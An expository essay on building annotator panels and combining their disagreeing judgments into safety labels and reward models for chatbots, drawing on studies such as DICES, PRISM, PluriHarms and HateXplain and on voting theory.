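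The arguments support giving exposed people extra weight more on how much a reply hurts than on how much harm to accept for the sake of open discussion. The first question is partly a matter of experience, and the people a reply hurts know that experience best, while the second concerns everybody. A developer could ask both groups both questions and report their answers separately, which would at least show whether the choice of population changes the verdict.

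### Recruiting the panel

The cheapest design is a convenience panel of whoever is available, usually workers on an online platform. It may be good enough to catch gross errors, but its judgments are weak evidence of what any wider population thinks, because nobody knows how the people who signed up differ from those who didn't.

Quotas improve on this by fixing how many people to recruit from each group. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models and rate the replies. For the United Kingdom and the United States, they bought samples of at least 300 people each, matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many platform workers would not dominate the sample, and they balanced each study by gender where they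 could.

Even so, the two "representative" samples differed somewhat from recent census figures, and the researchers could only partly correct this. The full dataset still leans White, Western and educated. A sample can also match a country on three characteristics and differ on a fourth, such as politics or how much time people spend online. "Representative" therefore means little unless the developer names the population and the characteristics on which the sample matches it.

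Selection by lot starts from a list of the whole population and gives everyone on it a known chance of being invited. This avoids the self-selection of people who sign up to a platform, and protects against differences that nobody thought to set a quota for. It costs more, and invited people can refuse, so organisers often draw the final panel by lot from those who accept, within quotas. Citizens' assemblies use this method. A lottery among users is fairly easy because the developer already has a list of them, but there is no list of everyone affected.

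Groups of equal size are easier to compare. Aroyo and colleagues planned DICES-350 to have an equal number of annotators, ten on average, in each of the 12 combinations of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. Recruitment and the removal of low-quality work left the groups unequal. Prabhakaran and colleagues count 18 White annotators from Generation X or older among the remaining 104, but only two White Millennials. (Their table also implies 34 members of Generation Z, where Aroyo and colleagues give 49, so any finding about age in these data needs some caution.) A panel with equal groups doesn't match the population of any country, and its simple majority verdict has no obvious meaning.

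Reweighting can restore that meaning by counting some people's answers more than others'. To turn the 70:30 panel into a 50:50 one, the developer would count each member of group A as about 0.7 of a person and each member of group B as about 1.7. But reweighting can give a few people too much influence. If White Millennials were 10% of the target population, reweighting DICES-350 would make each of its two White Millennials count as about five people.

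A safer design, called over-sampling, is to recruit more people from the small group at the start and then weight their answers back down. With 50 people from each group weighted to 70:30, the standard error of the overall result (its typical chance error) rises only slightly, from 4.4 percentage points to 4.8, while the standard error for group B, the people the developer was most likely to misjudge, falls from 7.3 points to 5.7.

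### How many people, and how many replies

Small panels give unstable verdicts. If 45% of a large population would call a reply unsafe, the population's majority verdict is "safe", but a small random panel still has a considerable chance of returning "unsafe".

| Annotators on the panel | Chance of an "unsafe" verdict |
|---|---|
| 3 | 43% |
| 25 | 31% |
| 101 | 16% |
| 1,001 | under 0.1% |

When people are nearly evenly split, going from three annotators to 25 helps less than one might expect. Where 95% of people agree, a majority vote of three annotators matches their view more than 99% of the time.

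For a single group, the usual formula for the standard error of a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n the number of people. For group B it gives √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or about 7 points, so the true figure could easily lie anywhere between about 66% and 94%. The gap between the groups is still beyond reasonable doubt, since it is 50 points with a standard error of about 9. But both the overall 45% and the reweighted 55% are only about one standard error from an even split, so a sample of 100 people is too small to show which side has the majority, whichever weights the developer prefers.

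More annotators per reply means fewer replies for the same money. Aroyo and colleagues collected 36,400 usable overall ratings by having 104 people judge 350 conversations. At three ratings per conversation, the same number of ratings would have covered over 12,000 conversations. The larger set is probably better for training a model to recognise plain violations, because it would contain more kinds of them. It would be close to useless for learning how groups differ, and adding conversations doesn't help with that if the same nine people represent a group throughout.

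Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest first having a broad panel rate the same items, so the developer can find out which annotator characteristics matter for the task. Later rounds then recruit by those characteristics only. A developer could also collect five ratings of each reply first and add a large panel only where the five disagree. This works well for a reply that 45% of people consider unsafe, since five random annotators will all agree only about 7% of the time.

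Random sampling works badly when the objections come from a small group. Suppose group B is 10% of the population, and 80% of its members object to a reply, compared with only 5% of group A. Five randomly chosen annotators will include no objector about half the time, so the reply will pass as uncontroversial. If the developer reserves two of the five places for group B, that chance falls to about 3%. Over-sampling small groups is therefore most valuable at the first stage, because most replies are reviewed only then.

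### Whether background predicts judgment

All this effort assumes that people's backgrounds are related to what they consider unsafe, and in DICES they sometimes are. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of the 23 Black annotators called the conversation about the "lynching tree" unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators. They chose this conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

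Prabhakaran and colleagues looked for group differences across all 350 conversations. For each group, they divided the agreement among its members by the agreement between its members and everyone else, both corrected for chance. A ratio above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. To test whether a ratio could be due to chance, they randomly shuffled the annotators' demographic profiles many times and checked how often a random group produced a ratio at least as extreme.

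Neither age nor gender mattered on its own. Of the racial and ethnic groups, only Latine annotators stood out, with a ratio of 1.14. Combinations of race and gender showed more:

| Group | Ratio |
|---|---|
| White men | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 1.20 |
| Black women | 1.13 |
| White women | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.54 |

The nine white men on the panel agreed with one another largely because they called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe, compared with about twice as often for the whole panel. Theirs was the only group ratio that remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

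Homan and colleagues used a different method on the larger DICES collection of 252 annotators. Their multilevel model estimates the effects of annotator, conversation and demographic group together, so that one strict annotator or one very harmful conversation isn't mistaken for a group difference. They too found that combinations of demographic traits mattered, with strong effects for South Asian and East Asian women. Every racial and ethnic group objected more to the more harmful conversations, and Indigenous and South Asian annotators did so most of all. The two analyses share data and several researchers, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

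Which groups matter depends on the task. Prabhakaran and colleagues also applied their method to D3, in which about 4,300 people from 21 countries judged whether social media comments were offensive, and found that age and region mattered on their own. So a developer can't take a list of relevant characteristics from one study and use it for every policy.

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) gives the most reason to doubt that annotators' traits matter much. In the study, 100 people in the United States rated the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also recorded ten demographic characteristics and many psychological ones, including moral values and empathy. These traits explained about 2% of the variance in the ratings, or about 7% when the analysis included interactions between traits, such as education and concern for others. Features of the prompts,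 such as whether they involved harm to children, explained about 27%.

The 2% is low partly because of the study's design. An annotator's traits stay the same from prompt to prompt, so on their own they can only explain why some people give higher ratings on average. Most of the variation was between prompts, which ranged from harmless to plainly harmful, and annotators' traits can't explain why one prompt is worse than another. Traits on their own also can't explain disagreements that cancel out. If group A were stricter about drugs and group B equally stricter about racist jokes, group membership would explain none of the variance, even if it accounted for every dispute.

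That defence has limits. Li and colleagues also tested whether traits changed how people reacted to particular kinds of harm, and found many such effects, but they were small. They had deliberately chosen mostly borderline prompts, on which personal differences should have affected reactions more than usual.

Still, 2% can be enough to change a close verdict. Suppose a panel is made up of two groups in a 70:30 ratio, and its answers to a yes-or-no question are about evenly split. If group membership explains 2% of the variance in the answers, the gap between the groups is about 15 percentage points. Counting the groups equally would then move the overall result by 3 points, enough to flip a verdict of 48% but not one of 40%. Balancing annotators' backgrounds is therefore reasonable when a verdict is close, even though background predicts an individual's label poorly.

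### Who is well served

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to simulate the effects of choosing different panels. In each simulation, a sample of participants picked a language model for everybody by choosing the one they rated highest on average. Some samples were representative and had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. Others had 100 people who were all men, all White or all aged 45 or over. The researchers then measured how well the chosen model suited the whole population and the people left out.

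Smaller samples more often picked a model that people liked less. In the American data, all-male panels made worse choices for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, and sampling from one group tended to leave the others worse off. All-White panels appeared to do better than representative panels for the population on average but worse for people who weren't White, so a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-White panels.

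No panel could please everyone. In the American data, the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside up to three others. The models date from 2023, and participants rated how much they liked a reply on a topic they had chosen, not whether the reply broke a safety policy. But the result about averages doesn't depend on either limitation, because an average can hide a minority's loss in any set of ratings.

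### What categories leave out

Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge using demographics as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly, but these proxies are imprecise. In PluriHarms, experience of toxic behaviour online and frequent use of social media were among the strongest predictors of high harm ratings. Men gave lower ratings, while race and ethnicity did not predict ratings on their own. In DICES, race predicted ratings but gender alone did not. Asking recruits about relevant experiences, such as whether they have been harassed online, would give the developer more direct information. These questions should supplement demographic quotas rather than replace them, since nobody has a full list of the experiences that matter.

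A more serious worry about small groups is that a handful of people will have to speak for millions. Homan and colleagues' findings about Indigenous annotators rest on ten people, under a label that covers American Indians, Alaska Natives, Indigenous Mexicans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. The low ratio for Asian women in DICES means that these nine women agreed with other annotators more than with one another, so they had no shared "Asian women's view" to represent. Leaving such groups out would be worse. A developer can instead recruit more people from them, publish the number of annotators behind every group figure, and report how much the members disagreed.

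A language requirement narrows the panel before any quota applies. PRISM recruited only English speakers, and PluriHarms only English speakers in the United States. Someone in Kenya or Mexico who rates chatbots in English on an online platform probably differs from most of their neighbours in education and time online. This may be tolerable for an English-language product. But if the same policy will govern replies in Swahili, the developer needs annotators who read Swahili and can't just translate the existing labels.

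Payment may also push annotators towards agreement. Homan and colleagues excluded 31 people after a screening that treated frequent disagreement as a warning sign. An annotator who needs the income and suspects such a screen has a reason to guess what most people will say. The data would then miss the disagreement that the developer recruited a diverse panel to find. Hourly pay, which PRISM used, removes some of this pressure. Developers could also screen for annotators who rush or contradict themselves on repeated items, instead of those who often disagree with others, and publish how many people they removed from each group.

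### Language models as stand-ins

Since recruiting people is slow and expensive, a developer might instead ask a language model how each group would answer. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, tested this with GPT-4 on DICES-350. The model was a good substitute for the average annotator. When it analysed each conversation before rating it, its ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with the share of annotators who said "unsafe". Even when its ratings were reduced to yes or no, they tracked the average better than about four-fifths of the individual annotators did. GPT-4o also did fairly well, although Bavaresco and colleagues had found that it agreed with the crowd less than chance would predict on the same conversations. The two studies used different instructions and different measures, so a model's value as an annotator seems to depend a good deal on how it is asked.

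GPT-4 failed as a substitute for annotators from particular groups. Movva and colleagues asked it whether White annotators or Black, Asian or Latine annotators had found a conversation more unsafe, and its answers had almost no correlation with the real differences. Noise in the human data may explain part of this, because with about 23 people per group, the measured gap on any one conversation can be off by more than 10 points. Newer models may also do better. But a developer who wants to use a model to save the expense of recruiting these groups could only find out by comparing its answers with ratings from real members of them.

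How closely annotators matched GPT-4 also varied about as much within groups as across the whole panel. A model prompted to answer "as a Black woman" therefore gives a single answer, when actual Black women would give a range of answers.

Movva and colleagues also found 21 conversations that GPT-4 called unsafe and most annotators called safe. In 15 of them, the chatbot either made a biased remark that most people let pass, such as a positive stereotype, or responded neutrally to a biased remark from the user. GPT-4's standard required the chatbot to condemn such remarks. It would probably have rated the evasive reply as the 45 did, and a developer who used it in place of the 100 annotators would then have adopted the stricter rule without anyone choosing it.

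## Combining labels into one verdict

Even a well-chosen panel of annotators will return conflicting labels, but most training and test sets store only one label per reply. The table shows the results of applying six aggregation rules to the evasive reply, both with the original labels, when 45 of 100 people said "unsafe", and after ten people corrected a mistake, when 35 did.

| Rule | 45 object | 35 object |
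|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Safe | Safe |
| Unanimity: drop every disputed reply | Dropped | Dropped |
| Average: store the share who object | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Expert decides if 40–60% object | Safe | Safe (no expert needed) |
| Lower threshold: unsafe if 25% object | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Veto: unsafe if most of any group object | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The expert's verdict assumes that she accepts a change of subject, as the experts who labelled DICES did. The annotators' opinions are the same in every row of a given column, so the developer's choice of rule decides the label. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such rules express different moral priorities, and that in high-stakes settings a developer may need a better justification for its rule than predictive performance.

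Requiring unanimity is less cautious than it looks, because it removes the hard cases from both training and testing. How often a panel agrees also depends heavily on its size. If each annotator has an independent 5% chance of dissenting from an otherwise unanimous view, a panel of three will agree on about 86% of replies and a panel of 100 on fewer than 1%.

Fazelpour and Fleisher distinguish excluding a view from weakening it. A majority vote excludes the 35 objections, while an average weakens them. With yes-or-no labels, the difference matters only if somebody uses the unrounded average, since rounding 0.35 to the nearest label gives the majority verdict. On a five-point scale, the two rules can differ even after rounding. If three people rate a reply's harm as 2, 2 and 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3.

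Experts who step in only for close votes have the most power over the most contested replies. Once the developer has corrected the mistakes, many of the remaining disputes will be about values, and knowing the company's policy well helps little in settling those.

Another option is to pick one annotator at random and use her label. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) notes that social choice theorists, who study rules for combining individual judgments, have found that nobody can gain by misreporting her opinion under this method. A minority would also get its way on a share of replies proportional to its size. But two identical replies could receive opposite labels, which is hard to defend to a user whose question the chatbot refused.

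### When a majority is likely to be right

The classic argument for majority voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote on a question with two possible answers, and each has the same chance p of choosing the right one. The chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

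where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If p is above one half, P rises towards certainty as the panel grows. If p is below one half, P falls towards zero.

| Annotators | Majority right if p = 0.6 | Majority right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The theorem assumes that there is a right answer that doesn't depend on how people vote, that each voter is more likely than not to find it, that voters err independently, and that they report what they believe. These assumptions are reasonable for some labelling questions, such as whether a reply names a real person or gives a working recipe for an explosive.

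Annotators' errors are often not independent. If a fifth of the hateful replies use slang that nobody on the panel knows, the majority will miss those replies however many people vote. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that people with different backgrounds bring different knowledge to a task, so they are less likely to make the same errors. The developer therefore has a reason to want a diverse panel even for purely factual questions, and to be cautious about a panel of AI annotators, since copies of one model share its systematic errors.

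When some annotators are more reliable than others, a simple majority is not the best rule. If their errors are independent, the best weight for each vote is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the annotator is right. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets more than five times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time, so one expert should outweigh five ordinary annotators who all disagree with her. This is a good argument for giving experts more weight on subjects like chemistry, but only if we can check how often they are right.

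There is no fact to check in the evasive reply. After the corrections, the 100 annotators agree about what the chatbot did but disagree about whether it was acceptable. If "safe" is the right answer, 81% of group A and 27% of group B were correct; if "unsafe" is right, 19% and 73% were. The same labels fit a panel that is good at judging safety and a panel that is bad at it, and the developer can't use the theorem to find out which one it has recruited. The developer could define the right answer as whatever most people in the population think. But then the theorem shows only that large samples reveal the majority view more reliably than small ones, which is no reason to follow that view.

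Someone who believes in moral facts can still use the theorem, but needs grounds for thinking that most annotators judge those facts well. Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on feminist standpoint theory to suggest that the majority sometimes doesn't. On this theory, people who have lived with a form of oppression and thought critically about it together can recognise things that others miss, for instance that a seemingly flattering phrase like "Strong Black Woman" can be a harmful stereotype. The theory also holds that members of a group have to work to gain this understanding, and that outsiders can acquire it too. It therefore supports weighting annotators by what they know more than by their demographic group.

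Majority voting can also be defended without appealing to moral facts. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority voting is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. Equal treatment of the options is the condition to question in safety work, because wrongly passing a reply may be much worse than wrongly blocking it.

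### Deriving a threshold from costs

Suppose a missed harm is three times as bad as a needless refusal, and let h be the chance that a reply is harmful. Allowing the reply has an expected cost of 3h, and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − h. Blocking is better when 3h is greater than 1 − h, which means when h is above 25%. In general,

threshold = cost of a needless refusal ÷ (cost of a needless refusal + cost of a missed harm)

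A developer may have to decide whether to allow a reply about mixing two cleaning products without knowing whether the fumes are dangerous. If the chance of danger is 30%, the expected loss is 0.9 from allowing the reply and 0.7 from blocking it, so the developer should block the reply even though it is probably harmless.

The share of annotators who say "unsafe" can be very far from h, even on a factual question, so it should not be used in place of h. Suppose the two cleaning products are equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and each of 100 annotators is independently right 70% of the time. If 35 say "harmful" and 65 say "harmless", the odds against harm are (0.7/0.3)³⁰ to one, or about 100 billion to one. Real annotators share some of their mistakes, so the true odds would be much less extreme, but a 35% share would still not mean a 35% chance of harm.

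When values differ, the share doesn't measure uncertainty. The 35 people who object to the evasive reply already know what the chatbot said, so learning more about the reply would not move the figure towards 0% or 100% the way it would for the cleaning products.

We can still use the share to estimate how many readers will object. Of 100 readers like the panel, 35 would each lose three units from seeing the reply, and 65 would each lose one unit from a refusal. Blocking is then better because it prevents a loss of 105 units and causes a loss of 65. But this calculation adds assumptions that the cleaning-product case didn't need. It treats an objection as a harm to the person who objects, and it assumes that this harm is three times as large as another reader's loss from a refusal. The reply should pass if the ratio is below about 1.9. The annotators who disagree about the reply will probably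 disagree about that ratio too, so a 25% threshold is a moral choice that the developer has to defend, even if it looks like a risk calculation.

Lower thresholds also need large panels. With three annotators, one objection is 33%, so under a 25% threshold any one of them can block a reply. If only 10% of the population objects to some kind of reply, panels of three would block it 27% of the time.

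### Vetoes for groups

A threshold doesn't distinguish 35 scattered objectors from 35 people who share a grievance, but a group veto does. If 35% of each group had objected to the evasive reply, neither group could have vetoed it. The veto applies because most of the objections come from group B, and most of that group rejects the reply.

It is hard to decide which groups should get a veto, and small groups will also veto some replies by chance. Suppose a developer divides its annotators into 12 groups of nine, much like the groups in DICES-350, and 30% of the people in each group's wider population object to a reply. Even though all 12 populations object at the same rate, there is about a 71% chance that at least five of the nine members object in one or more groups. A developer who wants group vetoes therefore needs either a few large groups or a veto threshold well above one half.

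Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, avoid choosing groups in advance. They give blocking power to any set of people who share a strong objection. Each person ranks several options and says which ones are acceptable. Under the "disapproval veto core", which adapts a rule by the economist Hervé Moulin, a set of people can block an option on two conditions:

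- Every one of them finds the option unacceptable.
- The share of all options that they unanimously prefer to it is greater than one minus their own share of the voters.

Suppose the developer writes four possible answers to the hateful remark, and all 35 objectors rank the evasive one last. They can block it because they all prefer three-quarters of the options to it, and 0.75 is more than 1 − 0.35. The 22 objectors from group B could not block it alone, because 0.75 is less than 1 − 0.22. A coalition's power to block answers grows with its size, and Moulin proved that giving a minority more than its proportional share of this power risks leaving no answer permitted.

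This rule may accept an option that most people reject if those people can't agree on what would be better. Dong and colleagues correct this with an "approval-weighted" version, which divides the coalition's size by the number of people who accept the option, not by the whole electorate. For the evasive reply, group B's 22 objectors divided by the 65 people who accept it is 0.34. That exceeds 0.25, the share of options that the objectors don't all prefer to the reply, so they could now block it by themselves. This version also blocks any option that more people reject than accept.

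Dong and colleagues tested the rules on 319 sets of four AI responses to ethical prompts. In 50 sets, the rule that accepts every response approved by at least half the people accepted one that a minority could have blocked under the proportionate rule. In 52 sets, the proportionate rule accepted a response that fewer than half approved. The approval-weighted rule is mathematically guaranteed to avoid both outcomes, and it did so in every set.

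In 175 of the 319 sets, at least one response was acceptable to everyone. Dong and colleagues argue that in such cases a group should not consent to the disputed responses, though the majority rule and both veto rules usually passed some of them. For the evasive reply, this suggests trying a different answer before outvoting anyone. A chatbot might briefly say that it doesn't share the user's view and then change the subject, which could satisfy most of the 35 without troubling the 65.

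These rules require people to compare several replies. If annotators see only one reply and mark it "safe" or "unsafe", the approval-weighted rule blocks it only when objectors outnumber the rest, which is the same as majority voting. Dong and colleagues also assume that people answer honestly, but anyone who understood the rule could gain blocking power by ranking a reply they dislike below its true place in their preferences.

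### Counting verdicts or counting reasons

Most safety policies list several violations, any one of which makes an output unsafe. Suppose three annotators check a reply against three of them.

| | Hateful | Misleading | Endorses a brand | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | No | No | Unsafe |
| Annotator 2 | No | Yes | No | Unsafe |
| Annotator 3 | No | No | Yes | Unsafe |
| Majority | No | No | No | Unsafe |

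All three annotators call the reply unsafe, but for each rule, two of them say the reply doesn't break it. The reply is therefore unanimously unsafe if the developer counts votes on the verdict, but breaks no rule if it counts votes on the reasons. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that when questions are logically linked, no voting rule can accept every consistent combination of individual views, treat people alike, settle every question by the same pattern of votes, and always give a complete and consistent result. A developer has to give up one of these requirements. It usually gives up the third, by voting only on the verdict or only on the reasons.

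The DICES team counted verdicts, reducing each person's 16 answers to one rating before comparing people. With many questions and few annotators, this method can turn occasional mistakes into many wrong verdicts. Suppose annotators tick "yes" by mistake on 3% of questions. Each would then wrongly call about 39% of harmless conversations unsafe, and a majority of three would do so for about 33%. If the developer counted reasons instead, two people would have to make the same mistake on the same question, which would happen in about 4% of harmless conversations.

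Counting reasons fails when each annotator has noticed a real problem that the others missed. The reply in the table may well be hateful, misleading and promotional at once. A developer that has kept the separate answers can look for replies where the two methods give different verdicts and have someone check the alleged violations. If the annotators overlooked each other's points, they can correct their answers. If they still differ, the policy has to specify which method applies. There is a good case for counting reasons when the developer must explain a refusal, because a user who asks which rule the reply broke should get an answer that most annotators would support.

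### Majority labels for hate speech

Annotators can also agree on the reasons but differ on the verdict. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words behind their choice. They disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, 42.6% had only "hate speech" and "offensive" labels, so everyone who labelled them saw something wrong but disagreed about how bad it was.

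Muhumuza and colleagues take this as a sign that people draw the line between offence and hatred in different places. The words annotators highlighted support this interpretation and make careless reading a less likely explanation. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of words both annotators highlighted by the number either highlighted. Among pairs who gave these posts different labels, the overlap was at least 0.3 in 73% of cases, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words.

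They also point out that people disagreed on 67.9% of posts labelled "offensive", compared with 50.5% of hate speech posts and 35.5% of normal posts. This is weaker evidence because "offensive" is the middle category, so a small difference in either direction produces a different label.

Three annotators are too few to show whether a split reflects different standards or a mistake. If three people shared exactly the same standards but each picked a wrong label one time in five, they would split on about 49% of posts, almost the rate in HateXplain. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that a 2–1 split may just mean one person misread the post. They also lacked information about the annotators' backgrounds, so they couldn't test whether the minority labels came from particular communities.

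They then trained three versions of BERT, an older language model. One learned from majority labels, another from the share of annotators who chose each label, and the third learned to predict each annotator separately and averaged the predictions. All three matched the majority label on 80–83% of undisputed posts but on only 55–58% of disputed ones. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training can't fix the labels and that developers should change how they collect them.

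The accuracy figures don't quite show this. A model that has learned a minority's view well will lose accuracy when it is scored against the majority label. And on a post that split 2–1, a randomly chosen member of the original panel would match the majority only 67% of the time. The confidence figures are more useful. When the majority-trained model was wrong about posts on the border between hate speech and offence, its average confidence was 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the model trained on individual annotators' labels. A developer could send uncertain cases to a human reviewer, but this won't catch them if training on majority votes has made the model confident.

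### Five ways to prepare the same ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how different ways of handling disagreement change a chatbot. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five chatbot replies on five qualities (toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness), which gave 27,375 ratings. The replies answered prompts about gender and came from a model without safety filters. About three people rated each reply, and in 85% of cases they didn't all give the same score on the five-point scale.

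Some differences followed group lines. Ali and colleagues report that men rated replies "18% less toxic" than women did. The figure is an odds ratio, as the regression results in the extended version of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* show, and the gap is smaller than it sounds: if half of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 45% of men would. On the same measure, the odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals and 44% higher for Black than for White participants. (The paper's abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives, which is the result for sensitivity.)

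Ali and colleagues next trained seven small and medium-sized language models on the ratings of one group at a time, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

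The choice of annotators affects the model, though not by much here. The scores don't show that one group's feedback is better. A model trained by Black participants may have learned what they consider emotionally aware and lost points because GPT-4o-mini applied a different standard. Members of each group also disagreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity of only 0.33 to 0.44 within groups.

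For the main comparison, Ali and colleagues prepared everyone's toxicity ratings in five ways and trained the models on each version.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each reply | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Pick one rating at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous replies | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that discarding it reduces safety.

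But the methods also differed in how much data they gave the models. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 replies, so keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many judgments as any method that leaves one rating per reply. The unanimous set was even smaller, perhaps 260 replies if toxicity followed the overall rate of disagreement. Ali and colleagues balanced the amount of data between demographic groups but not between these five methods, so part of the 53% may come from having more training examples.

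The result for averaging is harder to explain by the amount of data. Averaging also leaves one rating per reply, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating and clearly better than taking the majority rating. One likely reason is that an average preserves some of the strength of a dissenting view. Another is that three people choosing among five options often have no majority, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. Their "majority" ratings were therefore often random picks, which would explain why majority voting and random selection gave such similar results. The experiment is good evidence against taking majority votes on a five-point scale from very small panels, but much weaker evidence about a vote among 100 people.

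The number of options on the scale mattered as well. When Ali and colleagues merged the five points into "agree" or "disagree" and dropped the neutral ratings, toxicity fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242. Muhumuza and colleagues likewise recommend replacing the choice between "offensive" and "hateful" with a graded scale. A graded scale lets a developer distinguish mild objections from strong ones, though it won't make people agree, as the 85% in this experiment shows.

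All these scores depend on GPT-4o-mini. Two human experts checked 50 replies and agreed with its scores about 85% of the time, which is reasonable for a general trend but doesn't rule out a shared bias. Less toxicity also always counts as better in this comparison, so a chatbot that lectures users or avoids every difficult subject could score very well. The experiment shows which method reduced toxicity most, but not which represented the participants best, because Ali and colleagues didn't ask them whether they preferred the new models.

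### Adding every group's rules

A developer could also include minorities without counting votes on each reply. It would fit a readable rule to each group's labels, as Oesterling and colleagues did, then add the conditions from underrepresented groups' rules to the majority's rule. For example, if the majority objected to slurs and threats, and group B also objected to replies that let a hateful remark pass, the combined policy would forbid all three.

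This works well for people who complain that the policy misses a harm. Group B's objection would apply to every similar reply, including those that no member of group B labels. The policy would also state the objection openly, so other people could read and dispute it.

A procedure that only adds prohibitions does not help people who think the policy forbids too much. Suppose the majority's rule bans a slur that some members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly way. They want an exception, which this procedure cannot add. Muhumuza and colleagues warn that moderation systems often misjudge reclaimed slurs and other in-group language, and Fazelpour and Fleisher cite research in which models wrongly flagged posts in African American English as toxic. Minorities can therefore suffer from censorship as well as from hate, and this procedure can only make the censorship worse.

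Prohibitions also add up. If 12 groups each contribute rules that block 3% of acceptable replies, and the rules overlap only as much as chance would produce, the combined policy blocks about 31% of acceptable replies, which is stricter than any single group asked for. For the evasive reply, the method in effect gives group B a veto and overrides the 65 people who accept a change of subject.

A fairer version would ask every group what the policy should permit as well as what it should forbid. The developer could then test each proposed ban or exception on the other groups before adopting it, and publish how many people in each group accepted it. Many proposals, such as an exception for quoting slurs in a history lesson, would probably be accepted easily. But for the evasive reply, group B wants a ban on letting hateful remarks go unchallenged, while most of group A wants the policy to explicitly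 permit changing the subject. Unless the developer can find an answer that both groups accept, it has to overrule one of them.

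## Combining preferences in a reward model

Besides labeling items "safe" or "unsafe", annotators compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward model to the pooled answers and train the chatbot on its scores, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). No one has to choose a voting rule, but the fitting procedure still settles disagreements between annotators, because the scores can't match everyone's preferences.

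### The voting rule in the formula

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two replies, the formula gives the chance that an annotator prefers a to b as

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) ÷ (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

where exp(x) is e to the power x. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding ten points to every reply changes no prediction.

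The formula assumes that all annotators have the same scores in mind and sometimes make mistakes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when annotators want different things, the fitted scores put replies in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. Under this rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it, so an option's score reflects how often voters would prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

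The proof requires unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any reply any score. No real reward model meets these conditions exactly, so the theorem describes what training tends toward, and a particular model may differ.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. At the best fit, slightly changing any one reply's score can't improve the predictions, so each reply's average predicted win rate must equal its average actual win rate. A higher score means a higher predicted average, so the reply with the highest actual average must have the highest score.

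### Five annotators and three replies

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to pick a lock. The chatbot could give a full answer, give an answer with a warning, or refuse. Three annotators rank the full answer first, the answer with a warning second, and the refusal last. Two rank the answer with a warning first, the refusal second, and the full answer last.

With two points for a first place and one for a second, the full answer gets 6 points, the warned answer 7 and the refusal 2. The warned answer wins, although three of the five annotators prefer the full answer to it. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the same comparisons has the same result:

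| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first reply | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Warned answer or full answer | 40% | 58% |
| Full answer or refusal | 60% | 78% |
| Warned answer or refusal | 100% | 82% |

The model's predictions are wrong for every pair, and for the first pair it predicts the opposite preference. Only its averages are correct, at 70% for the warned answer, 60% for the full answer and 20% for the refusal.

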